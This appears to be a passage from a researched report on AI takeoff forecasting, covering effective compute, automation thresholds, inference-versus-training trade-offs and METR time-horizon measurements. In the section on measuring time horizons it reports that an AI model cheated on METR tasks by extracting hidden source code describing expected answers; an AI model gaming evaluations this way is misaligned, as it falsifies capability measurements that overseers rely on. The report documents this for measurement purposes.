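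Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Developers have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't yet say how much compute AI needs to improve at other work.

### What the modellers and a reviewer think

Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension, and gives examples of what this misses. Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, greatly reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but adds few new ones. A new design might add many abilities while doing little to reduce the compute needed for existing ones. Some training steps also must happen one after another, so adding chips doesn't speed them up. *GATE* cites an estimate that limits of this kind could become severe for training runs beyond about 10^28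 to 10^31 FLOP. Epoch keeps the single measure because researchers know too little about how gains in efficiency relate to gains in new abilities to model them separately.

An economist who reviewed *GATE* for Epoch AI recommended publishing it and thought its compute-based approach was justified. The reviewer's main criticism was that the model holds constant how well people and AI complement each other, even though AI that now helps experienced workers might later supervise or replace them. The reviewer also wanted a clearer explanation of how training compute trades off against compute at run time, and asked what would happen if software progress followed an S-curve instead of continuing exponentially.

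In these comments, the reviewer largely doesn't challenge the use of a single number to represent an AI's abilities. But the reviewer was assessing a macroeconomic model, and whether one number is enough is mainly a question for machine learning researchers. The reviewer's approval is therefore better evidence that the economics is sound than that this assumption is true.

### Is the link true by definition?

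Researchers usually have to estimate algorithmic progress indirectly. They measure how much better models have become, subtract the improvement they would expect from extra compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Economists estimate productivity growth the same way.

Suppose a new model trained on 10^27 FLOP performs as well as older methods would have with 10^29. Researchers conclude that algorithms are 100 times better and assign the new model 10^29 effective FLOP. A model with 10^29 effective FLOP then performs at this level by definition, because researchers chose the number to match the performance. They would have assigned the same number if the improvement had come from better data.

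The AI Futures Model similarly defines an AI's effective compute as the training compute developers would need to match its performance with present-day methods, and estimates it from METR's time horizons. One of the model's developers has said they would like to interpret effective compute as abstract capability. So a graph from the model showing time horizons rising smoothly with effective compute isn't independent evidence that compute determines capability.

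The assumption can still be tested. If it holds, an estimate of effective compute from one kind of test should predict results on others, including tests that developers haven't trained for. The correlations between benchmarks support this for the abilities that benchmarks cover. Researchers can also train models with different methods and different amounts of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did, to see whether the exchange rate between methods and compute is constant.

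In some forecasts, such as Kwa's calculation from uplift, an error in the estimated growth of effective compute cancels out. It doesn't cancel when the top threshold is based on the brain, as Davidson's 10^36 FLOP is. Going from 10^28 to 10^36 effective FLOP takes 7.2 years if effective compute grows 13-fold a year and 4.8 years if it grows 45-fold. Much of the difference between those growth rates comes from disagreement about algorithmic progress, which researchers estimate as a remainder.

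A third estimate comes from the ECI, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released more than a year earlier. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap implies only a 12-fold increase in effective compute. The slope probably overstates the effect of compute, because larger models also tended to be newer and have better algorithms. If so, the conversion understates how much effective compute has grown.

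### A curve with more than one dimension

Suppose each task requires both problem-solving, which AI can practise on questions with checkable answers, and judgement, which it has to learn from slow experience. An AI can do a task only if it is good enough at both. The share of tasks automated then depends on the AI's level of each ability, and how that share grows depends on how quickly each ability improves.

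The example below uses invented numbers. Task requirements are spread evenly over the ranges of two abilities, problem-solving and judgement, and a task that needs a lot of one is no more likely to need a lot of the other. The share of tasks AI can do is then the fraction of the problem-solving range it has covered multiplied by the fraction of the judgement range, so an AI halfway through both can do 25% of tasks. AI needs 5 OOMs of effective compute to go from the bottom of the problem-solving range to the top.

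| What tasks require | OOMs to reach 20% | OOMs to reach 100% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving only | 1.0 | 5 | 4.0 OOMs |
| Both, with judgement also taking 5 OOMs | 2.2 | 5 | 2.8 OOMs |
| Both, with judgement taking 10 OOMs | 3.2 | 10 | 6.8 OOMs |
| Both, with judgement stuck halfway for lack of data | 2.2 | Never | None, because the share stops at 50% |

Adding a second ability can narrow the gap or widen it. If both abilities improve at the same rate, AI takes longer to become useful, because few tasks require little of both, but the remaining tasks then follow quickly. If judgement lags, the last tasks take far more compute. And if judgement depends on data that developers can't get, extra compute eventually stops helping, even though problem-solving keeps improving.

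The narrowing in the second row depends on the problem-solving and judgement requirements being unrelated. If the tasks that needed the most problem-solving also needed the most judgement, and both abilities improved together, the curve would be the same as in the first row.

Current AI looks more like the last two rows than the second, because its abilities are uneven and it has improved most at tasks whose answers are easy to check. The third row can still be drawn as a single curve against effective compute, with a wider gap, as long as the two abilities keep improving at the same relative rates. The last row can't, because more data would raise the share of tasks automated with no change in compute.

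Cunningham and colleagues build a version of their model with two capabilities. A "narrow" capability helps AI improve algorithms, and a "broad" one raises economic output. Only the narrow capability feeds back into AI progress, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the economy changes little. They think narrow progress could spill over into broad capability, for example if a narrow system discovered how to make AI learn efficiently on the job.

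Davidson's model calculates two automation shares, one for research and one for the rest of the economy, from the same effective compute. It can treat research as easier to automate than other work, but it therefore can't represent AI continuing to improve at research after its progress on other work stops.

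## How does inference compute change the thresholds?

An automation curve based on training compute gives each AI a fixed set of tasks, but what an AI can do also depends on how much compute is used to run it. Extra inference compute lets a model work longer on each problem, which can make up for a smaller training run. It also lets developers run more copies, and AI can't readily automate a task until there are enough copies to replace everyone who does it. Both uses draw on the same chips, so doubling the compute per task halves the number of copies.

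### Thinking longer instead of training more

Developers can trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023, *Trading off compute in training and inference*). Having a model write out a chain of thought improves its answers but takes more compute to run. Pruning a model, which means removing parts of the network, lets it run on less compute but makes it perform worse.

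In Davidson's main example, OpenAI had a model generate 100 solutions to each math problem and then evaluated which was best. This improved the results as much as making the model 30 times larger.

The method works when a model is occasionally right and a checker can recognise the right answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

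1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, but a model that solves it 0.01% of the time has only a 1% chance. The benefit of extra attempts depends just as much on how well a checker can tell right answers from wrong ones. With a 2% success rate, about 98 of the 100 answers are wrong, and a checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers lets through about five of them along with the two right ones. An answer picked at random from those seven is right less than a third of the time. Extra attempts therefore help most with programs and proofs, which are quick to check, and least with work such as business strategy, where answers are slow to check.

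Extra attempts also use compute on every problem, while training happens once. Suppose that the small model took 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 10^16 FLOP per attempt, and that the larger one needs 30 times as much for both. The small model with 100 attempts per problem then uses less total compute than the larger model with one attempt, up to about 400 million problems. If the larger model also needs 30 times as much training data, as the Chinchilla scaling law implies, its training takes 900 times as much compute and the break-even point rises to about 13 billion problems. Extra attempts therefore suit rare, valuable problems better than work that people do billions of times a year.

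Reasoning models have made the exchange rate harder to measure. They have had extra training and also use more compute per answer, so comparing them with ordinary models doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from each. Their gains in programming and mathematics contests, where answers are easy to check, may also not carry over to other work.

### How many copies can developers run?

In the Full Takeoff Model, each task has a running requirement as well as a training threshold. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the running requirement at 10^17 FLOP per second for the hardest tasks and 10^15 for AI that can do 20% of tasks, both with 2020 algorithms. These requirements are 2 OOMs apart, while the training thresholds are 4 OOMs apart. Davidson gives two reasons for the difference. A model that needs 10 times as much compute to run typically needs 100 times as much to train, and training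 on longer tasks increases the compute needed for training but not for running.

Davidson assumes that an AI gets three times as much done as a human worker because it doesn't sleep or take time off, and multiplies this by two because it is better motivated. For research, he multiplies by another 10 because it thinks faster. One copy then does the work of about 6 people in the general economy and 60 in research. At 10^17 FLOP per second per copy, matching one person in the general economy takes about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, close to the 10^16 that Davidson's summary uses.

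The summary estimates that by the time a developer trains AGI, there will be enough compute to run about 10 trillion AGIs. A simple calculation reproduces the figure:

1. Training AGI takes 10^36 effective FLOP.
2. If training lasts four months, or about 10^7 seconds, the chips perform 10^29 effective FLOP per second.
3. At 10^16 FLOP per second each, the same chips can run 10^13 AGIs.

That is more than a thousand for every person alive, which is why Davidson found that a shortage of running compute seldom delays automation. The model assumes that 1.6 million people do software research, a figure the *Takeoff speeds report* describes as 10 to 100 times too high. If they split their time evenly over five remaining tasks, each task takes the work of 320,000 people, which about 5,300 AIs could do if each matched 60 people. At 10^17 FLOP per second each, those AIs need 5.3 × 10^20 FLOP per second.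 A tenth of the training chips would provide nearly 20 million times that.

### Using spare copies to replace training

Davidson expects developers to use surplus inference compute to reach full automation with a smaller training run. In his example, a developer trains an AI with 10^34 FLOP, 1% of what AGI requires. The developer's chips could run 100 billion AGIs, so if the weaker AI needs 100 times as much inference compute to do the same work, they can produce the output of 1 billion AGIs.

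A simple formula covers examples like this one:

extra running compute = (training needed ÷ training done)^e

Here e is the number of OOMs of extra running compute needed to replace one missing OOM of training. In the example above, e is 1. Davidson also imagines a training run 10 times too small that needs 100 times the thinking time, which makes e about 2. OpenAI's mathematics result gave a lower e, about 0.35 or less, because the small model's 100 attempts used only 3.3 times as much compute as one attempt by a model 30 times larger. But mathematics is close to a best case because its answers are easy to check.

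The table shows how many AGIs' worth of work the training chips could do if AGI needs 10^36 FLOP.

| Training run (FLOP) | Shortfall in training | AGIs' worth of work if e is 1 | AGIs' worth of work if e is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 | None | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 10^35 | 10 times | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| 10^34 | 100 times | 1 billion | 10 million |
| 10^33 | 1,000 times | 10 million | 10,000 |

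Output falls quickly as the training run shrinks, because the developer has fewer chips and each task takes more thinking. How far a developer can shrink the run depends on how many people AI has to replace. Davidson estimates that tens of thousands of people work on software for the most advanced AI, so the work of 10 million AGIs would be plenty for that field but far too little for the world economy.

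Davidson thinks that trading extra inference compute for training compute could shrink the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs), possibly more. Including this trade in the model brings full automation forward by about five years in his best-guess scenario. At 0.5 OOMs of growth a year, five years corresponds to 2.5 OOMs, although automating software research earlier also speeds up the remaining progress. The model caps how much training compute the trade can replace, and Davidson ranks this cap as the seventh most important parameter for takeoff speed.

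The trade also changes the gap between 20% and 100% automation. Suppose a billion copies are enough at both ends, and e is 1:

- **At 100%:** the chips from a 10^36 run could operate 10^12 copies at 10^17 FLOP per second, 1,000 times more than necessary. The run can therefore shrink by 1.5 OOMs, which removes 1.5 OOMs of chips and requires 1.5 OOMs more thinking.
- **At 20%:** the chips from a 10^32 run could operate 10^10 copies at 10^15 FLOP per second, only 10 times more than necessary. The run can shrink by 0.5 OOMs.

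Inference compute lowers the top threshold from 10^36 to 10^34.5 and the bottom one from 10^32 to 10^31.5, which narrows the gap from 4 OOMs to 3. This assumes that longer thinking helps equally with every task. If nobody can check the answers to the last tasks to be automated, the top threshold stays at 10^36 and the gap widens to 4.5 OOMs. Inference compute makes useful AI arrive earlier in both cases, but it shortens takeoff only if it also helps with the hardest tasks.

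Extra inference compute could also weaken government limits on training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team for an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Under the formula, a model trained just below this limit and run with 100 times the usual inference compute could perform like one trained on 10^25 FLOP if e is 2, or 10^26 FLOP if e is 1.

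*GATE* explicitly models the competition for chips. Training and inference compute both affect the share of tasks AI can do, which economists call the extensive margin, and the amount of AI labour available for each automated task, the intensive margin. On GATE's default curve, longer thinking equivalent to 1 OOM more training compute would let AI do about another 15% of tasks. But chips used for this thinking can't also run extra copies on tasks AI already does. GATE's idealised planner chooses between training larger models and running more instances of existing ones, whereas Davidson's model sets the shares of compute for different uses by assumption.

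### When copies run short

Davidson gets a surplus of copies because he estimates that training AGI takes a lot of compute. A developer able to do a training run of 10^36 effective FLOP must have a huge number of chips. If AGI needs only 10^28 FLOP, the same four-month calculation gives 100,000 AGIs, or 10,000 if the developer uses a tenth of the chips. Davidson acknowledges that if the requirement is below about 10^28, there may be too few AGIs to speed up research much.

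Lower thresholds have become more plausible since Davidson wrote. Suppose the best AI of 2026, trained with about 10^28 effective FLOP, could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. Its training chips could run a million copies, each using 10^15 FLOP per second, which is enough to replace about 6 million people. If cognitive work occupies the equivalent of a billion people, 20% of it takes 200 million, so developers would need 33 times as many chips. If each task also took 10 times as much inference compute, they would need 330 times as many. AI would then be able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks but wouldn't have automated that many, so takeoff as Davidson measures it wouldn't have started.

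Other chips could fill part of this shortfall, since the largest training run uses only a small fraction of the world's computing power. For the *Takeoff speeds report*, Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US think tank, estimated that the world's separate graphics chips could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. This estimate, from around 2022, includes chips in gaming computers, and Davidson warns that it could be wrong by a factor of 10. Running nonstop with 2020 algorithms, those chips could have replaced only about 4 million people. The Full Takeoff Model doesn't separate compute used for AI from other compute, which Davidson considers a weakness.

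Better algorithms may not help as much with running AI as with training it. Davidson's calculation of 10 trillion AGIs assumes they help equally, because it uses the same software multiplier for both. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that an algorithm could reduce the compute needed to train an AI without reducing the compute needed to run it. If a factor of 1,000 in the 10^36 effective FLOP came from such improvements, the chips could run 10 billion AGIs instead of 10 trillion. With 10^28 effective FLOP, the same correction would leave enough compute to run 1,000 copies of the AI at the 20% mark.

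The shortage may also be smaller, because Davidson counts AGIs by dividing the available compute by what the most demanding task needs, and many tasks need far less. A calculator uses vastly less compute than a brain to do arithmetic, and specialised AI can be similarly efficient at recognising faces.

The number of copies needed also depends on where displaced workers go. *GATE* considers two extremes, in which they either all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce. Suppose a billion people do ten equally common tasks and AI takes over eight. If everyone moves, 500 million people do each of the last two tasks, and AI needs enough copies to replace all of them. If the displaced workers leave the workforce, each remaining task still has 100 million people, so AI needs a fifth as many copies. The last stages of automation therefore need more compute when displaced workers can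 move easily to other tasks.

### When AI can do a task but costs too much

Even with enough chips, an employer won't use AI if running it costs more than paying a person. Automating a task saves money only when

running compute × price of compute < hours of human work × hourly wage

Davidson left running costs out of the automation share because an AI that used 10^15 FLOP per second, like the brain, would cost only about $10 an hour. But his model assumes AGI needs 10^17 FLOP per second to run. At the same price per FLOP, that costs $1,000 an hour, or about $167 for each hour of human work it replaces in the general economy and $17 in research, where an AGI replaces ten times as many people. AGI would then be cheap for research but too expensive for most office work.

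If FLOP per dollar doubled every three years and algorithms became twice as efficient every two and a half, the cost would halve about every 16 months, falling from $167 to $20 an hour in about four years.

Extra inference compute can make a weak AI able to do a task, but at a higher cost than a human. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $25 an hour and takes three hours to reconcile a small firm's accounts, for a total of $75. An AI that costs $10 an hour to run can attempt the job in an hour, but succeeds only 5% of the time. If the developer runs 50 attempts and a perfect checker picks out a correct one, the success rate rises to 92%. Those attempts cost $500, nearly seven times as much as the bookkeeper.

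At that halving rate, the price would take almost four more years to fall to $75. A larger training run could also close the gap by reducing the amount of thinking the job requires. If e is 1, the run would have to be about 7 times larger, or 0.8 OOMs. The task has two thresholds, one at which AI can do it at any price and another, 0.8 OOMs higher, at which AI is worth using. On Davidson's straight line, which rises by 20 percentage points per OOM, raising every task's threshold by 0.8 OOMs would lower the automation share by 16 points at any level of compute.

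The delay varies a lot with the value of the work. If a specialist charged $2,000 to check a bridge design and the AI needed the same 50 attempts, at a total of $500, using the AI would save $1,500. This weakens the link between difficulty and the order of automation, because AI may take over a hard task that people charge a lot for before an easier one that they charge less for.

A shortage of chips would strengthen this effect. At $1 per chip-hour, each set of 50 attempts uses 500 chip-hours, so automating the bookkeeping saves $0.15 in wages per chip-hour and automating the design check saves $4. If demand raised the rental price to $3 an hour, the design check would still be worth automating, but the bookkeeping would take even longer to become worth automating. Davidson's forecast that AI will undercut people therefore depends on chip production keeping pace with demand.

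Running costs also affect how to read the Remote Labor Index. If its evaluators raised their spending limits and allowed more attempts at each project, AI's success rate would probably rise, but the score would then measure what AI can do at a price that many of the clients wouldn't pay.

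## Can the length of tasks AI completes link compute to automation?

Nobody can observe the automation share directly, but METR can measure the length of the tasks that AI completes. Task length and compute have both grown exponentially over the same period, so some forecasters use task length to link effective compute to the automation share. They estimate how task length grows with effective compute, then what share of work consists of tasks up to a given length.

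### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI runs. METR's current test, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks: 157 in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, five larger research-engineering projects, and 66 software actions that take less than a minute. METR pays professionals to attempt the longer tasks, mostly without AI assistance, and gives bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, or an informed estimate if nobody succeeded.

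According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times per task and fits a logistic curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of task length. If a model completes 87% of ten-minute tasks, 70% of one-hour tasks and 40% of eight-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% success at about four hours.

The longest time horizon of any model doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days counting only from 2023. METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

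Long time horizons are hard to measure because METR has few long tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. Only five of the 31 tasks have measured human times, the longest of which is 18.5 hours. A reading of 30 hours would therefore depend on a few estimates and on the shape of the fitted curve.

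Cheating also distorts time-horizon measurements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

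### From compute to horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the horizon grows in proportion to compute. Their argument has three steps:

1. A model's horizon depends only on its effective training compute.
2. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much compute developers spend on experiments.
3. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and the compute used for research and development both grew at constant rates. This is possible only if each percentage increase in effective compute always raised the horizon by the same percentage.

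The relation is then a power law, and they estimate its exponent at about 0.45:

horizon ∝ (effective compute)^0.45

Doubling the length of tasks AI can complete, called its horizon, takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. Because better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. If human researchers also contribute to better algorithms in the model, the growth rate of the horizon falls by about 45% instead.

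To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of compute, so differences in horizon should come from compute alone. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for differences between families and tests. But they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the largest models did slightly worse than the line predicts. Part of the shortfall may be because Llama's developers trained every size on the same amount of text. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95%, though they don't consider the evidence decisive.

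If they are right, a slowdown in compute growth would delay long horizons. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, they expect AI to reach a one-month horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, they expect a delay of seven years.

They also estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, while compute in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold. On a log scale, algorithms account for about 46% of the growth in effective compute, and so of the growth in the horizon. Together, the two rates imply that the horizon doubles about every 200 days, which is close to the long-run trend but slower than the 131-day doubling time since 2023. Either effective compute has grown faster since 2023 or each OOM now adds more to the horizon.

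Recent progress at Anthropic tests the assumption that only compute improves algorithms. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, according to METR, the company's capability index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Whitfill and colleagues could still explain it if Anthropic spent much more compute on experiments. But if AI labour is responsible, the horizon can grow faster than compute, and their proportional rule fails. They acknowledge that the rule would stop holding once software progress could sustain itself.

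### The compute needed for an Automated Coder

Before it switched to uplift, AI Futures Project used the time horizon to set the top threshold of its coding curve. It estimated the effective compute of past models and plotted their horizons against it. It then guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need, extended the trend to that horizon, and used the effective compute there as the threshold.

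The first difficulty is choosing the horizon an Automated Coder would need. Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The second is deciding whether each doubling of the horizon takes as much effective compute as the one before. The AI Futures Project assumes by default that each doubling takes less, so the horizon grows faster than exponentially.

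Suppose the best model has a horizon of four hours at 80% reliability, the figure that the writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives for Claude Mythos Preview. If the next doubling takes 0.66 OOMs, the compute still needed is:

| Compute for each later doubling | To reach one working month | To reach 100 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer OOMs than the last | 2.9 OOMs | 5.4 OOMs |
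| The same | 3.6 OOMs | 10.4 OOMs |
| 10% more OOMs than the last | 4.4 OOMs | 23 OOMs |

The three assumptions give similar answers for a one-month horizon. For a 100-year horizon, which takes nearly 16 doublings, their answers differ by more than 17 OOMs because a small change in difficulty compounds with every doubling. Under the assumption in the first row, the horizon becomes infinite after 6.6 OOMs.

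Kokotajlo's December 2025 forecast was similarly sensitive to the assumed trend. When he replaced the faster-than-exponential trend with an exponential one, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. With an exponential trend and a four-month doubling time, the date was 2030.

The argument for easier doublings is that AI will eventually do better than people on tasks of every length. Its horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. This is a good reason to expect the trend to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't establish when. The results from Llama and Qwen bend slightly downwards. Kokotajlo leaned towards attributing the faster doubling since 2023 to reinforcement learning, rather than to the start of an upward bend. Developers began to use far more compute for reinforcement learning in 2024, and they can't keep increasing it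 at that pace once it makes up most of their training compute.

He was also nervous about relying on the horizon at all. As he understood it, more skilled people had done METR's longer tasks, which makes their lengths hard to compare. A model that improves on some tasks can also get a shorter horizon because of the way METR fits its curve.

### From horizon to a share of work

Even an accurate horizon isn't an automation share. Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, converts one into the other for AI research with four assumptions:

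- The difficulty of a task is the time a human expert needs for it.
- A model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer.
- Each task counts in proportion to the hours it takes.
- Above a certain length, the share of working hours spent on longer tasks falls as a power law.

The result is

share of work only people can do = S × (horizon ÷ h)^(−k)

where h is the length at which the power law starts and S is the share of hours spent on tasks longer than h. The exponent k determines how quickly long tasks become rare. Tadepalli estimates it at 1.31 from the human completion times of METR's own tasks, starting the power law at four hours. Each doubling of the horizon then multiplies the remaining human share by 2^(−1.31), or 0.40, so AI takes over 60% of the work that was left.

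With k at 1.31, going from 20% to 99% automation takes 4.8 doublings, because the human share falls from 80% to 1%. The table repeats this calculation for both ends of Tadepalli's range and converts the doublings into effective compute at 0.66 OOMs per doubling.

| k | Evidence | Work removed per doubling | Doublings from 20% to 99% | Years at 131 days per doubling | Years at 196 days per doubling | Effective compute |
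|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | METR's tasks, power law from one hour | 30% | 12.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 8.1 OOMs |
| 1.31 | METR's tasks, power law from four hours | 60% | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.2 OOMs |
| 1.87 | Open-source developers' tasks, power law from four hours | 73% | 3.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 OOMs |

The last column estimates the compute gap without relying on brains or IQ. Its middle value of 3.2 OOMs is smaller than Davidson's 4, but the formula never reaches 100%, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 1.7 OOMs. If the horizon has grown faster since 2023 because each OOM adds more to it, while effective compute has grown at the same rate as before, each doubling of the horizon takes only 0.43 OOMs and the middle value falls to 2.1. These gaps are for AI research, which is probably less varied than cognitive work as a whole.

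### Could AI research sustain its own acceleration?

Tadepalli built this conversion to find out whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no more chips and no more human researchers. His answer depends on two conditions, both of which have to hold:

- **Capability:** each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double the amount of research that would be possible if AI did its own tasks instantly. The tasks left to people set this limit.
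- **Efficiency:** each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double the work that a unit of compute does on tasks AI can already perform.

The tasks left to people would limit progress if only efficiency improved, and developers would have to spread the same chips over more and more tasks if only capability improved. Under his central estimates, each doubling of research effort produces 3.45 doublings on the capability side and 1.07 on the efficiency side, so both conditions hold, the second one barely. Both held in 49% of the 200,000 simulations in which he varied the inputs. He warns that this is not the probability of such an acceleration, because the inputs are too uncertain.

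The capability estimate counts only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from software, because compute is fixed in this scenario. Even with k at 0.52 and his other inputs unchanged, the estimate would be about 1.4, which is still above the threshold. An error in k therefore changes how quickly AI takes over research much more than it changes his conclusion. Learning the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress sustains itself, while learning k would remove only 2%.

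The model is weaker in leaving out the compute researchers need for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite, that experiments are the only input to better algorithms, which rules out self-sustaining progress from the start. Tadepalli takes his software share from their estimates but doesn't adopt their explanation of where software progress comes from. His result depends more on which assumption is right than on the difference between 49% and any nearby number.

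### Which tasks are missing?

Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours in Tadepalli's sample. At a horizon of 16 hours, the formula puts the share that only people can do at 0.74 × 4^(−1.31), or 12%. It therefore implies that Claude Mythos Preview could do 88% of AI research in early 2026, but the uplift estimates of 1.6 to 2.5 for that year correspond to at most 60%.

Tadepalli never uses this level because he needs only the rate at which the human share shrinks. But that rate comes from the same sample of tasks, which METR chose to measure models, not to represent how researchers spend their time. There's little reason to expect long tasks to be as rare in research as in a test suite where each one is expensive to build.

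The sample is also small at the top. Only 15 of its 96 tasks take longer than four hours, and it leaves out every task that nobody completed under timed conditions. That removes 26 of the 31 tasks in METR's suite that take eight hours or more. Tadepalli estimates k from the formula

1 ÷ k = average of ln(task length ÷ 4 hours), weighted by task length

The 15 tasks total roughly 100 hours, and their average logarithm is 0.76, which gives k = 1.31. Suppose the 26 missing tasks took 16 hours each. They would add 416 hours with a logarithm of 1.39, and k would fall to about 0.8. Going from 20% to 99% automation would then take about 8 doublings of task length. At 131 days per doubling, that is 2.8 years, and it would require 5.2 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Real research projects can last months, so the true k could be lower still.

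Tadepalli's other evidence doesn't settle this. Participants in the developer study that gives 1.87 were asked for tasks of at most two hours, so it contains few long ones. OpenAI's GDPval gives 1.34, but experts reported their own times, the figure counts each task equally regardless of length, and most of the tasks are unrelated to AI research.

### Is 50% reliability enough?

AI fails half the time on tasks at its 50% reliability horizon, but the second assumption treats every task shorter than that as automated. Tadepalli argues that the choice of reliability cutoff doesn't affect his result, because he uses only how fast the horizon grows, and the 50% and 80% horizons double equally fast on METR's tests.

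Results may differ on real work. OpenAI has recorded how often its agents complete research tasks without help, and the technology site iXBT reports the figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The last two rows below are rough calculations. They assume that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length, and they extrapolate beyond the reported task lengths.

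| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold, close to the pace on METR's tests, but the 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold. With k at 1.31, the growth in the 50% horizon would remove 72% of the remaining human work, and the growth in the 80% horizon only 28%. If researchers need 80% reliability before they stop supervising a task, automation could be much slower than the 50% trend implies. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, and harder requests would hide some of the progress.

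Naam reaches a similar conclusion. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, he also puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, and at about nine for Google. About five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, and forecasts based on the index are 33 and 41 times longer than his estimates, respectively.

Some of that difference comes from how METR defines length. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while an expert who already knows the project could be up to ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as ten hours might take an OpenAI researcher one hour. A constant factor of ten would delay any given level of automation by a little over three doublings of task length, but it wouldn't change the rate. However, Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that the trend on METR's tests also overstates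 the rate.

### Two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty

The first assumption, that length measures difficulty, fits AI's abilities poorly. In OpenAI's records, agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of requests to create training and test environments and 25% of requests to write code for running models. Differences in length may explain some of this spread, but OpenAI describes its models' abilities as uneven. In the *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* study, length had only a small effect on success.

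METR's tasks also tend to be tidier than real work. METR rates each one on 16 kinds of "messiness", and the average task has 3.2 of them. It acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work in that a computer can score them, their scope is clear and they require little outside context. Reinforcement learning works best under the same conditions, so horizons on these tasks probably grow faster than on the rest of a researcher's job.

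Models that complete long tasks can still have poor judgement, as the tasks METR added in November show. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Their judgement is improving, though. On test design, Claude Opus 5.5 now gets "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago got "clearly below the bar". But Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check. Without such a trend, a forecaster can't say how many doublings of the horizon it would take to automate the part of research that involves choosing what to work on.

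## Is AI research automated before the rest of the economy?

AI research is a tiny part of the world's cognitive work, but takeoff models give it a separate automation curve because automating it speeds up AI progress. Automating accounting, for example, raises output, and some of the extra money pays for larger training runs, while automating the design of algorithms and chips makes effective compute grow faster directly. The more research AI can do before it starts to transform other work, the faster the rest of takeoff goes.

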